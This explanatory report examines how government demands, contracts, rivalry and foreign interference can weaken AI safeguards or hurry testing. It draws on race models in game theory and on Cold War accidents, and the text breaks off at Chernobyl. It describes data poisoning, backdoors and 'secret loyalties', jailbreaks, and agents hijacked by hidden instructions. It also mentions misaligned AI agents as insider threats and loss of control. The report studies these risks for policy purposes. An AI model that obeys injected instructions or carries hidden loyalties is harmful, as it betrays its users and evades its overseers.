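# How national and geopolitical pressure can weaken AI models or hasten risky development

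## What does it mean for a state to compromise an AI model?

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from large collections of text, images and other data, and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarising legal files. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Governments buy from these companies, regulate them, subsidise them and sometimes spy on them, while watching other governments do the same. These actions can change the models or how much anyone knows about them. The usual worry is that a state will weaken a model's safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters, monitors and access limits meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. A state can also press a developer to release a model before testing is finished, secretly tamper with a model, or hide its faults. Each of these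 acts calls for different evidence.

### How a model gets its behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. Developers first gather material from across the internet and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful content. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) for weeks or months, until the model has picked up the patterns in the data. A state can influence these stages from outside. Its rules on chips and data help determine who can train a large model. A hostile intelligence service can also plant text on public websites in the hope that the developer will collect it, a technique known as data poisoning. *AI Integrity*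 (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is knowledgeable but not yet ready to sell. In post-training, people write good answers for the model to imitate, or rate the answers it gives, and further training rewards the better ones. The model also learns to refuse some requests at this stage. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, so a company in a hurry can save time here. Most post-training data is private, and an outside attacker would usually need an insider's help to reach it. A government with power over the developer can more easily get access by asking the developer directly.

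The developer then builds a system around the model. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters that check what goes in and what comes out. Because a filter is separate software, the developer can switch it off for one customer without changing the weights that everyone else uses. The usage policy, which sets the contractual rules on what customers may do, is separate from both the model and the system. A contract can permit something that the model still refuses to do, or forbid something that it will do on request. A government that negotiates a new usage policy therefore changes its rights as a customer, but the model and the system may stay the same.

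A developer keeps more control over a closed-weight model than over an open-weight one. Customers of a closed-weight model send requests to the company's servers and never hold the model itself, whereas anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where no one is monitoring. A state can therefore retrain an open-weight model as it likes without the developer's permission, but it cannot later force the developer to recall the model.

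Distillation can copy some of a closed model's abilities. A developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them; some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The method cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to copy, but it spreads abilities quickly, and the copier does not have to reproduce the teacher's refusals.

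Some attacks do not change the model itself. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, targets AI agents, which browse the web, read mail and run code with little supervision. The attacker hides instructions in a page or message that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. According to the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025), prompt-injection attacks succeeded less often as 2025 went on, but sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A foreign intelligence service can try either method without any access to the developer.

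### Model integrity

Information security has established terms for this kind of damage. *Data Integrity*, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, lists three properties of a secure system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information, and availability means that their access is timely and reliable. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* collects more than twenty wordings from federal documents, many of which depend on whether a change was unauthorised.

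Banerjee and Aarne apply the three properties to AI. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and an attacker who knocks out a data centre with a flood of traffic disrupts availability. Integrity fails when someone tampers with the weights, the training data or the systems around them, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They think integrity is the neglected property. Outages cost companies revenue, so companies have a commercial incentive to protect availability, and the research organisation RAND has published a plan for protecting weights from theft, but no comparable framework exists for tampering. Tampering is also harder to detect in a model than in ordinary software, where a reviewer can compare two versions of the code. A model's behaviour is the result of training, and poisoned examples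 may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

These categories don't separate attacks cleanly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies both jailbreaks and backdoors under integrity, though it treats a jailbreak as a temporary effect caused by a user and a backdoor as a persistent flaw introduced through the supply chain. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticizes NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI for listing identical attacks, such as indirect prompt injection, under different headings. How long a change lasts and who made it matter more for judging what a state has done than which category it falls under.

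The word "unauthorised" creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose a government asks a developer to alter a model quietly, and the chief executive agrees. The person with authority over the model has authorised the change, so on many of NIST's wordings it would not count as a compromise. Banerjee and Aarne's definition does cover this case, because they define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", and the change is secret. Yet their list of likely attackers consists of nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups, and by nation-states they mean adversaries of the United States. They mention "domestic capture" when they discuss political bias, but their list has no separate entry for a home government that pressures its own industry.

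Under a wider definition, a model has integrity when it behaves as its developer openly says it does and nobody has secretly or improperly altered it. A secret change violates that integrity whether the actor behind it is foreign or domestic, and whether or not that actor had the legal power to make it.

### Four effects of state pressure

State pressure can affect a model in four ways. A developer may openly lower a safeguard, for example by announcing that the model will now answer questions it used to refuse. The developer may also cut testing short. Someone inside or outside the company may secretly alter the model's behaviour. Finally, the people who know about a fault may conceal it.

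An openly lowered safeguard is a policy choice, though it may be a bad one and could easily do more harm than a clumsy backdoor. Customers know what they are getting, researchers can measure the difference, and a legislature can object or a later government can reverse the decision. A hidden change removes those remedies, because customers go on relying on a published description that is no longer true and outside testers do not know what to look for. This is why a hidden change is called a breach, even if it turns out to be fairly harmless.

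Concealment is also a breach, even though nobody has altered the model, because it makes the developer's public account of the model misleading. Whether shortened testing is a breach depends on what the developer says about it. A company that discloses that it tested a model for two weeks instead of the usual eight has made a choice that others can criticise, but a company that publishes its usual assurances without doing the work behind them has misled its readers.

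The weak point here is the word "openly". A developer that promises very little has few promises to break, and Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, particularly those used only internally. Openness can also be partial. A ministry and its supplier may both know that a filter is off while the public does not. The ministry has then not been deceived, but the people on whom it uses the model may have been.

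### Five kinds of pressure

Direct demands and legal orders are the easiest pressures to document, and the US government used both in June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* that the trigger was apparently a jailbreak that Amazon had found. In a statement he reprints, Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company added that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide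 range of forbidden abilities.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that the company did not want this arrangement in the long run.

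Both steps restricted access, and neither loosened a safeguard. In security terms, the directive to Anthropic damaged availability but not integrity. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* (2026) describes a sharp turn by an administration that had begun by removing rules on safety reviews and was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. So a state that intervenes does not always want a less cautious model. The directive also shows why openness matters, since people can challenge an order in court only if they know about it. A company that had lost access sued the government over the directive, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026).

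A state can also pressure AI developers through contracts, less visibly than by giving orders. Banerjee and Aarne cite figures that put the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts at $269 million in August 2022 and $4.3 billion a year later. These figures are old and don't measure any effect on safeguards, but they give a sense of how large the financial incentive can be. A customer that size doesn't have to demand changes, because a supplier can work out which refusals are likely to lose it the next contract.

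Fear of a rival can compromise a model without any instruction from the state. Company staff shorten the tests because they believe a foreign competitor will develop the technology first, perhaps after hearing it repeatedly from ministers. In hostile interference, another state acts against the developer's wishes and normally without its knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne judge nation-states the most likely to attempt this because they have the budgets, the skills and a record of sabotaging other technologies, though the diplomatic consequences of getting caught restrain them. The attacker would aim to insert a backdoor or, in future models, a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests.

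| Pressure | Typical form | Likely effect | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct demand | A request or threat from an official to a company | A safeguard lowered or access restricted; concealment, if the request is confidential | Company staff; the public only if someone leaks or the company announces it |
| Law | A statute, licence rule or formal order | An open change in safeguards, access or permitted answers; silence, if the order imposes it | Customers, courts and rival firms; for a secret order, only the recipient |
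| Money | Contracts, subsidies, access to computing power | A looser usage policy or fewer refusals for the paying customer | Contract officials and company staff; outsiders if the terms are public |
| Fear of a rival | A belief that another country will arrive first | Testing cut short | Employees and outside evaluators, who may see the haste but not its cause |
| Hostile interference | Poisoned data, a recruited insider, an intrusion | Behaviour secretly altered | The developer's security staff and specialist auditors; possibly nobody until the behaviour appears |

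### The attribution problem

Companies also hurry for profit. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, and this would be true even without competition between countries. A developer that slows down to do safety work bears the burden itself, while society at large gets the benefit. A foreign rival gives the developer another reason to hurry.

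Expert surveys do not separate competition between states from competition between AI developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists on 24 risks, held over three anonymous rounds in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They rated "competitive dynamics" level with the most severe risks, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (more than a million deaths, for example, or losses above $100 billion), and about 7% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The survey defined the risk as covering competition "by AI developers or state-like actors", so it can't show how much of the 16.6% is due to states. The figures are also averages of opinion, not observed frequencies, as the study warns.

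A case counts as geopolitical only if there is evidence of the state's part in it, such as a letter, a law, a contract term, an official's on-the-record statement, or an intrusion that investigators have traced. Of the two interventions of June 2026, the one involving Anthropic is better documented, as the company could give the exact time the directive arrived, 5:21 p.m. The account of the request to OpenAI rests largely on an unnamed source and a leaked memo. *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, says a White House official has since told CNBC that the government neither approves nor rejects releases and that companies still decide for themselves. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to comply, since it saw the limited release as a path to a public launch. It seems the state did make the request, but it is less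 clear how free OpenAI was to refuse.

Fear of a rival is the hardest pressure to prove. A company that says it must move fast because of China may believe it, or may have found that the argument persuades regulators, and its public statement would be the same either way. Better evidence would be an internal decision to drop a test that cites the foreign competitor as the reason, or a change of pace that followed a government's intervention and that the company's market position does not explain. Requiring such evidence probably undercounts the true number of cases, by an amount nobody can estimate, because a successful confidential request may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

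## Why would rivalry make a careful developer accept more risk?

Outsiders can check whether fear of a rival would be a good reason for a developer to cut its testing short, though they can rarely prove that it was the actual reason. The usual tool is game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Several researchers have used it to work out when a developer that would rather be careful does better by taking a risk.

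### A race in which precautions cost speed

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's level of safety is s, the AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

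A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by letting its own safety fall just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays back, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays back as long as

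s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, it would lose the race, because the follower could overtake with a safety level of 0.3 and would prefer a 30% chance of success to the payoff of 0.25 from staying behind. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can choose s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%.

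Neither team in this example is reckless. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader ends up with an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower with 0.2. If both had kept to complete safety, the leader would still have won, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5 respectively. But if only the leader insists on complete safety, the follower can overtake with a safety of just under 0.8, which it prefers to the 0.5 it would get for losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might slide into this position gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

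### More teams and more information

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is high, skill and resources decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The teams take no precautions at all if μ is near 0, because skimping is then almost the only way to get ahead.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. When μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, the paper's formulas give a 67% chance of disaster for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and 83% for five. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

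Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. With the same values of μ and e, two such teams run a 50% risk of disaster instead of 67%. A team without this information chooses one moderate level of safety, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind gives up most of its precautions. If this carried over to governments, publishing careful measurements of how closely Chinese models trail American ones could do harm. But the result depends on each team choosing only once, and it changes when competitors can watch and respond to each other.

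### How people behave in a simulated race

These results describe what perfectly calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put real people in a simplified race. They recruited 471 participants through the online research platform Prolific and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both companies chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

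Choosing Unsafe also earned more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, but could then lose it along with everything earned in the rounds. The risk of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices the winner had made, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

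The data did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, in roughly 56% of decisions from the second round on. A separate test of their willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the share of Unsafe choices was 64%.

The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the clearest pattern was imitation. For players who had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and too weak to conclude that it drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two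 full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 in one and 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates pointed the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The design also limits what the experiment can show about rivalry. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group without one for comparison. Unsafe also paid more in each round, so some people probably chose it for the money. In the 10% group this was sensible, as two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe. The setback affected only the winner, whereas an AI disaster might affect everyone. The experiment does support the claim that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when they may lose their winnings. Whether ministers or chief executives with far more at stake would do the same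 is an open question.

### When a disaster would ruin both sides

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a longer race, in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing down so that safety can keep up.

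If the danger is small compared with the gain from advancing, the firms race, because each can guarantee itself more profit by going at full speed, whatever the other does, than pacing would bring. If the danger is large compared with the gain, a permanent race is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so this result doesn't require either to be public-spirited.

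Between these extremes, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival races regardless. The leader's total profit, relative to its initial profit rate, is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. Slowing down reduces its profit by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make racing the better choice. If the rival had been willing to pace once it caught up, both firms would have done better by slowing down.

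So a large shared risk can remove the reason to race, which is the main theoretical objection to the idea that rivalry always makes developers less careful. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and the leader keeps racing. The model also assumes that both firms know how large the danger is. A government that wrongly believes the danger is small has the same incentives as if it really were small.

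Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's models only after a fixed delay between development and release. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build by secretly breaking the pace before its rival reacts. When the level of danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay is, and when it is high, pacing survives any delay. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

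Information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model but helps slow it in Fudenberg and Koh's, because developers can use it differently. Armstrong's teams decide once, so they can use knowledge of a close rival only to judge how much safety they must give up to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, so each can punish cheating it sees, and the prospect of punishment keeps both slow. Rivalry between states lasts for years and each side adjusts to the other, so the second model is probably the better guide on this point. If so, even a perfectly safe AI programme would be a problem if it were classified, because a rival that cannot see it has to allow for the possibility that it is racing.

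### What the incentive to race consists of

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the separate forces that make a company hurry. The paper covers the period from when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main calculation, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

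The paper asks how much safer an extra month of delay would have to make the world before a company accepted it. It measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a fall of 0.25% is enough. A racing company demands 8.3%, about 33 times as much, for three reasons:

- *Discounting* accounts for 0.25%. Money that arrives sooner is worth more, and this is the only reason that remains under the common rule.
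- *The hazard externality* adds 0.5%. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, but a company that speeds up counts only the loss of its own.
- *The contest* adds 7.5%. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of becoming the market leader, at its rivals' expense. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, instead of one in three.

The contest looks overwhelming, but Gan did not observe its size. The paper assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so. It is the part that discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements. Gan reports how the results change with a lower risk, and also with the order in which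 the model removes the forces:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing the contest after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The two forces multiply each other, so the order in which they are considered matters a great deal. A company that counted the full danger of its own speed would still compete for the prize, but much less aggressively. At the lower level of risk, the hazard externality accounts for more than half of the gap on average, so it would be wrong to cite the paper as showing that competition for the prize accounts for nearly all of the gap.

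One company's restraint achieves little in this model. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

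The three companies in this calculation are domestic competitors and no foreign country is involved, so commercial rivalry alone is enough to produce the 18-month race. A government could make the race worse by adding to the prize, for example with a large contract for whichever company wins. In Gan's model, raising the prize from a half to three-quarters of what the companies stand to gain pushes them to the maximum possible research effort and increases the risk from 75% to 81%. Lowering the prize to a quarter reduces the risk to 49%.

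### Does safety really cost speed?

In the Armstrong model, every unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. This assumption is a poor one for some safeguards. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. Customers won't pay for a model that leaks their data or ignores their instructions. Weak safeguards can also slow a company down, as Anthropic found when a jailbreak apparently led to the government's order of June 2026.

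The assumption fits better where a safeguard delays release. If a developer spends eight weeks testing a finished model, it releases the model eight weeks later, and a rival can use that time to gain ground. Rivalry is therefore likely to make developers cut testing sooner than the refusals and filters that paying customers want. It probably also weakens precautions against rare disasters the most, because customers don't notice when those are missing.

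Safety work can also encourage companies to take more risk by making speed seem less dangerous, which cancels part of its benefit. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety research from 5% to 25% leads the companies to raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would be about 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety.

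### Countries are not single players

All of these models treat each competitor as one player with one set of aims. Fudenberg and Koh's players are firms, and only a footnote mentions that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In a country, companies decide how long to test, ministries decide what to buy, and the legislature decides whether to set rules. These bodies often disagree, so the country has no single level of safety. Even a single administration can change course, as the US administration did in June 2026.

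Developers also race against rivals in their own country. In the Armstrong model with open information, the leader's safety depends only on the team in second place. If an American company leads and its closest rival is also American, a Chinese laboratory in third place does not affect the leader's safety, as long as every team has the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams but do not model this case. If it does differ, the leader has to stay ahead of every follower, so its safety cannot exceed the smallest value of Δ/e among them, where Δ is a follower's gap behind the leader and e is its enmity.

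Suppose a domestic competitor is 0.1 behind the leader, with an enmity of 0.25. This holds the leader's safety down to 0.4, a 60% risk of disaster. A foreign laboratory is 0.3 behind. If its enmity is 0.5, it would allow a safety of 0.6, so it has no effect and the whole risk is commercial. If its enmity is 0.9, it would allow only 0.33, and the risk rises to 67%, with geopolitics contributing the extra seven points. These numbers are invented, but to blame a foreign rival for a developer's haste, someone would have to know how far behind that rival is, how badly it wants to avoid losing, and whether a domestic competitor was already forcing the same choice.

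### If losing is itself a catastrophe

Supporters of racing often reply that the stakes are higher than these models reflect. On this view, the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world permanently, and if that country is a hostile dictatorship, its success is as bad as any accident. This corresponds to an enmity, e, close to 1 in the model. In the example with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 reduces the leader's safety to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

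A team that succeeds with probability s has an expected payoff of s, and a rival's certain success gives it 1 − e. A government with e = 0.9 would accept up to a 90% chance of disaster to avoid seeing its rival succeed safely. How extreme that is depends on what counts as a disaster. For a company, it might mean a ruined product and some lawsuits, in which case a high e is unremarkable. Even so, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because coming first is not worth much, or because the disaster could get the technology banned completely. If disaster means human extinction, e = 1 means judging life under the rival's dominance to be no better than everyone's death, including that of the rival's own citizens.

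Supporters of a figure near 1 would have to show that arriving first gives a decisive and lasting advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously but cite scholars who doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent, and others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Supporters would also need evidence of how the rival government would use its advantage, which depends on its aims and can't be inferred from its technical progress.

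A separate argument, often confused with this one, is that the rival would be careless. Carelessness lowers the chance that the rival's AI works, and therefore the value of letting the rival win, without changing e. If e is 0.5 and the rival's AI is certain to work, standing aside is worth 0.5. If the rival runs a 50% risk of disaster, standing aside is worth only 0.25, and a developer may reasonably take larger risks to get there first. This argument requires no claim about tyranny, but it does require evidence that the rival is less careful than the developer making the argument, and would remain so if that developer slowed down.

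Rendall and colleagues object that treating a race between the United States and China as a contest over who wins leaves out most of the danger. They count three risks. The first is that the other side wins, which racing does not rule out. The second is war. A race would encourage governments to hand military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones, to machines. Because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, each side could also misjudge the other's strength or fear that it was about to fall behind for good. The third is that people lose control of the AI, in which case it matters little which country built it.

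The Armstrong model includes the risk that a rival wins and the risk of a disaster in which control of the AI is lost, but it leaves out war. Including war would weaken the case for racing even when e is high, because a team could lose everything before anyone finished building the AI. It is hard to say how much weaker the case would be. Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over a technology that most politicians still regard as science fiction, though they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving very quickly.

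In the formula s = Δ/e, e is the follower's enmity, because the leader gives up only as much safety as it must to keep the follower from overtaking it. The leader's own fear of losing doesn't affect its choice as long as both sides know where they stand. When they don't, each side's own enmity affects its choice. If the United States is ahead, the risk therefore depends heavily on how much China fears an American victory. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which would give a Chinese official who believed it a reason to start racing.

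## What did haste and secrecy do in earlier state programmes?

Nobody has seen a race to superintelligence finish, but states raced to build other dangerous technologies during the Cold War, often in secret. Official inquiries and historians have reconstructed some of the resulting accidents in enough detail to show which decisions went wrong and who knew about the danger beforehand.

### Windscale, 1957

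Britain built two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. By 1957 the government also wanted a hydrogen bomb. It was in a hurry because an international ban on nuclear tests looked possible, and because a working weapon might persuade the United States to resume the nuclear cooperation that Congress had cut off in 1946. The reactors therefore had to make more plutonium, as well as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in bombs, which they were not designed to make.

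The demand for bomb material left little time for the interruptions the Windscale reactors needed. Neutrons knock atoms out of place in a reactor's graphite, storing energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. Staff released this energy by warming the graphite, but they did so less often over the years. In October 1957 they warmed the No. 1 reactor, thought the release was dying out, and warmed it again. Their instruments did not measure the hottest parts of the core. Fuel caught fire, and staff had to flood the reactor with water to put it out. The committee of inquiry's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* concluded that the second heating came too soon and was too fast. That demand explains why nobody wanted the reactor to stand idle, but it explains less directly why staff misread the temperatures that morning.

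An MP asked for an independent inquiry, but the Atomic Energy Authority had already appointed its own with the prime minister's approval, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. The inquiry's chairman, Sir William Penney, ran the laboratory that designed the bombs, and the other members were the deputy director of another of the Authority's laboratories and two of its engineering consultants. They interviewed 37 people in nine days and criticised the Authority. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, then told the Commons that he wanted to give the country "the fullest possible information", but according to Hansard he published "a less technical version" of the findings.

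The full report stayed secret for three decades. Macmillan was negotiating with Washington at the time, and historians generally think he feared that the details would put Congress off sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. He hid how badly the Authority had prepared for the fire, but he could not hide the fire itself, because officials had to destroy the milk from 200 square miles of countryside (Flynn, 2023, *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*).

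Neither reactor ran again. Parliament set up a nuclear inspectorate in 1959, but exempted the Authority's own sites from licensing.

### The Nedelin disaster, 1960

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in intercontinental missiles, although American politicians were warning of a missile gap in Moscow's favour. The Soviet government wanted a missile that could match the American ones, and its new R-16 was due to fly in July 1961. According to the rocket designer Boris Chertok, cited in Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin brought the first launch forward so that it would come before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

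Nedelin commanded the missile forces that would receive the R-16 and chaired the commission that oversaw its tests, so he faced the deadline and was also in charge of the people who could have delayed the launch. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the last two days from documents and survivors' accounts. The crew fuelled the missile on 23 October. Safety rules required everyone who was not needed to leave, but Nedelin stayed, along with about 150 other people. The commander of the test range could not make Nedelin leave because Nedelin was his superior.

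The crew then found a fuel leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers judged acceptable. A faulty control panel burst the wrong set of membranes, letting corrosive propellant into the pipes of the first stage, and from then on the missile could stand fuelled for only two days. No procedure existed for draining it, and draining would have made it unusable for another attempt. The range commander later said his team had proposed draining it anyway, but the leadership refused. Instead, technicians began replacing parts on the fuelled missile.

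On 24 October they ran several tests at once to save time. One test left a sequencing switch in the position it should have reached only after launch. By the time anyone noticed, others had turned on the missile's batteries and opened the membranes in the second stage. The fuel and oxidiser ignite on contact, and only a single valve now kept them out of the engine. As someone turned the switch back to zero, it opened the valve. The second-stage engine fired into the fuel tank below it, about half an hour before the planned launch. Around 250 people were near the missile, and Nedelin was sitting within 20 metres of it.

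The official death toll was 92, though Russian sources disagree about the total. Investigators found that a design flaw in the control system directly caused the fire, and that resetting the switch before connecting the batteries would have prevented it. The flaw might have caused an accident even on a relaxed schedule, but the deadline helps explain why the crew was repairing a fuelled missile and doing steps out of order. Nedelin's presence helps explain why so many people were standing beside it.

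Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the families of the other victims to tell the same story. At first, officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients. The magazine *Ogonyok* published the truth in 1989. Foreigners had known the outline much sooner. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* dates the first public information to December 1960. The secrecy therefore hid the disaster from Soviet citizens for far longer than from the rival it was meant to deceive.

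Leonid Brezhnev, who led the investigation, said the guilty had already been punished. His commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the launch sequence and better safety measures. It also wanted the launch pad repaired within 15 days and test flights resumed in November.

*Ogonyok* blamed the race with the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. The race probably explains the missile, but it doesn't fully explain the launch date, which was tied to an anniversary of no military value. The R-16's designer, Mikhail Yangel, was also keen to impress the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, when a rival Soviet designer already had a missile of his own.

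### Chernobyl, 1986

Chernobyl is relevant here because people inside the Soviet programme knew about the reactors' fault for years. The Soviet Union built the reactors to generate electricity, though, and no foreign competitor set the timetable. The fullest account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7 after the agency's safety advisory group. It includes a Soviet commission's report that is harsher than the group's own.

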